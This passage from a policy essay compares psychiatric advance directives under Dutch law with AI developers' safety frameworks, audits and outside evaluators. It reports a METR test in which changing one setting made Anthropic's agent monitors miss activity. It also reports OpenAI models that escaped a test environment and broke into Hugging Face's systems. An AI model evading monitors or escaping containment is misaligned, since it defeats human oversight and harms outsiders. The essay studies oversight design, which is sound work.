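Assessors on hospital wards usually agree on whether a patient has capacity, but nobody seems to have established a comparable test for a company. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure for profit. Such a board may help a company resist that pressure, but its discretion does not provide a way to tell when the company has given in.

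Gergel and Owen want assessors to compare what P says during an episode with what he wrote when well. Assessors could similarly compare a company's decisions with its earlier policies. They might look for a threshold the company narrowed shortly before applying it, or a security standard it relaxed days before a release. Anthropic has done both, and the reasons it gave may be good. Such changes often have an innocent explanation, so they could justify an outside review but not a finding of impaired judgement.

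A company also has no well period to use as a baseline. P's doctors know what he is like when he is well, which is most of the year, but Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote its first policy in 2023. No one can wait for the competitive pressure to pass and then ask the company whether it approves of what others did.

P's relatives see his signs at home, but outsiders mostly see what an AI developer chooses to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees have. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents.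 Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors missed it. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

That flaw was technical and did not show that anyone's judgement was impaired. Staff are probably the best witnesses to impaired judgement, and are the nearest thing a company has to P's relatives. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

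### Power, duration and harm to others

Hospital staff can detain P even if he objects, once a Dutch judge has authorised it, but a voluntary AI policy gives outsiders no such power over a developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they would halt development if their safeguards proved insufficient. Four scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic, one of the four, has since dropped its commitment to pause.

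More recent promises are not much firmer. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacks strong enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

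OpenAI's four-member Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a model, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is closer to a judge's than the committee's is, because it does not depend on the company's own rules.

P can also bind himself without anyone else doing the same, but a developer may accept restraint only if its rivals face it too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for industry-wide legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Karnofsky doubts that an agreement among the companies could replace such a law, because he thinks some developers close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

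The psychiatric case supports a short hold with a fixed end much better than an open-ended halt. P is usually in hospital for weeks, and he can rewrite the directive when he comes out. Delaying a release for three weeks is similar, but a company that pauses for years may never regain its position. But some of the harm that a hold could prevent is also permanent, since a company cannot take back a stolen model.

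The largest difference is who suffers if nobody intervenes. With AI, it can be outsiders who had no part in the decision to run the risk. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models.

The main reason for overruling P when he is likely to lose his furniture is that he asked for this in advance. The state doesn't need earlier consent to restrain a developer that endangers other people. Dutch law already applies this principle to P, because it overrides even his competent refusal if somebody else faces a considerable risk of serious damage. A company's claim to run its business as it likes is also weaker than a man's claim to decide what happens to his body.

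Precedent autonomy therefore matters much less for AI. The override question becomes easier, but the trigger question remains because somebody must still establish the risk. An earlier commitment is still evidence of what the developer considered too dangerous before it had a particular model to sell. It might also justify intervening before the risk is high enough for the state to act on its own authority, and P wants to use his directive in the same way.

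### The Dutch roles in a disputed evaluation

Anthropic and METR disagreed over whether the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's research threshold. Their dispute shows which parts of the Dutch procedure have a counterpart in AI.

| Role in Dutch law | Nearest counterpart in the dispute | Does the counterpart exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| The treating clinician knows P and reports that the state has arrived | Anthropic's own experts and the two officers who make the finding | Yes |
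| The uninvolved psychiatrist examines P and gives a statement | METR | Partly; Anthropic agreed to the review but did not have to wait for it |
| The named person knows P's signs and, under the 2006 Act, could ask for a court order | An employee who reports a concern, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for a review | Partly; neither can take the case to an outside body under Anthropic's policy |
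| The prosecutor decides whether to petition the court | California's attorney general, who can sue over false statements or a breach of the state-required framework | Partly; the case would be about a breach, not about whether to act now |
| The judge rules before compulsion begins | The European Commission, which can evaluate and restrict a model | Partly; Anthropic's policy does not make it wait for a ruling |
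| The clinician gives temporary care before the ruling (in the Dutch draft only) | Precautionary safeguards, such as those OpenAI applied to Astra | Partly; the developer chooses them, and no ruling has to follow |

Suppose all these roles had existed when Anthropic wrote its August report. Its experts would have reported an acceleration just below the required factor of two. METR would have given its own statement and might have added, as Brinsa says it did, that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A prosecutor could then have petitioned because two qualified assessors disagreed, and a judge would have read the unredacted evidence and heard the company.

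The ruling might have depended on which version of Dutch law the judge followed. Under the 2006 Act, the judge could have ordered Anthropic to respond if a plausible crossing was accepted as enough. Under the present law, which also requires serious harm, the petition would probably have failed, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR calls this an early warning threshold. Like P's fast speech, it is meant to prompt action before harm is likely, so requiring proof of serious harm would defeat its purpose.

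A judge might not have resolved the factual dispute either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The judge would have needed a rule for which side wins when the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic's policy doesn't include one.

Timing is the best argument for temporary measures. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold nearly four months after the date of the disputed models, long enough for the time horizon of the best models to double. Under the Dutch pattern, a petition would have let somebody impose extra security and monitoring immediately, but only until the ruling. A company can take such steps within a day, as OpenAI's precautions with Astra show, but it might not do so if it disagreed with the person asking.

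Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation process that would fill part of the gap. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if nobody had dealt with them. METR would then have someone to appeal to when Anthropic disagreed, although the government body would still need the power to act.

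### The case for outside certifiers and the case against

Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed verification of any slowdown, because none of them can credibly slow down on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information to test companies' systems and safety claims. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. An annual audit may reveal that a company has broken its rules, but it happens too rarely to establish that a threshold has just been crossed.

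However, outsiders usually know less about the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The later assessment at Anthropic was longer, but METR still had restricted access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

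Better access would help, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but it would not remove the problem. Charnock and colleagues think that judging whether today's safety methods will work on future models takes expertise comparable to a senior researcher's, and few organisations are qualified to do such reviews. P has the same difficulty with an uninvolved doctor. But the developer's greater knowledge is useful to others only if the developer reports it accurately.

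Outside review also takes time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, partly so that evaluators already know the systems when something goes wrong.

A deadline for evaluators would prevent endless delay, but it could also make the check meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. A developer could go ahead if the evaluators did not finish in time. A Dutch court also has a deadline, but P stays at home until the judge rules, unless another law allows compulsion. For a dangerous model, it would be safer to let a short hold continue until the evaluators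 had finished, with a limit on how often they could extend it.

Capture is a subtler problem, because an outside certifier may come to depend on the company it judges. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR's need for access is probably more important, since an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will not invite it back.

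*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several remedies, including pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation would weaken personal ties, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. A waiting period before evaluators may join the company they assessed would do more to protect their independence.

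Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would let them suppress the reports the public most needs to see. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments expose only the companies that agree to them, which is a good reason to make assessment compulsory.

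Finally, outsiders may raise false alarms. If dangerous models are rare, even a careful certifier will sometimes stop a harmless one, and a less careful competitor could gain from the delay. Separating the alarm from its confirmation would reduce the damage, as it does for P, because an evaluator's first warning would trigger a closer review and perhaps extra monitoring, but not a halt.

A more objective trigger could also leave less room for dispute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. An outsider with the data could check this loss much more easily than judge whether research has doubled in speed. But Kaplan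 (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A model could therefore stay within the limit and still acquire dangerous abilities.

How many false alarms to accept depends on whom they harm and how. A wrongly detained patient loses his liberty, while a developer that wrongly has to wait three weeks mainly loses money. If the certifier misses a dangerous model, many of the people harmed will have had no say in the matter. That is a reason to tolerate more false alarms about models than about P, provided that the holds are short. But a certifier that repeatedly stopped harmless models would eventually struggle to get anyone to comply, even when the danger was real.
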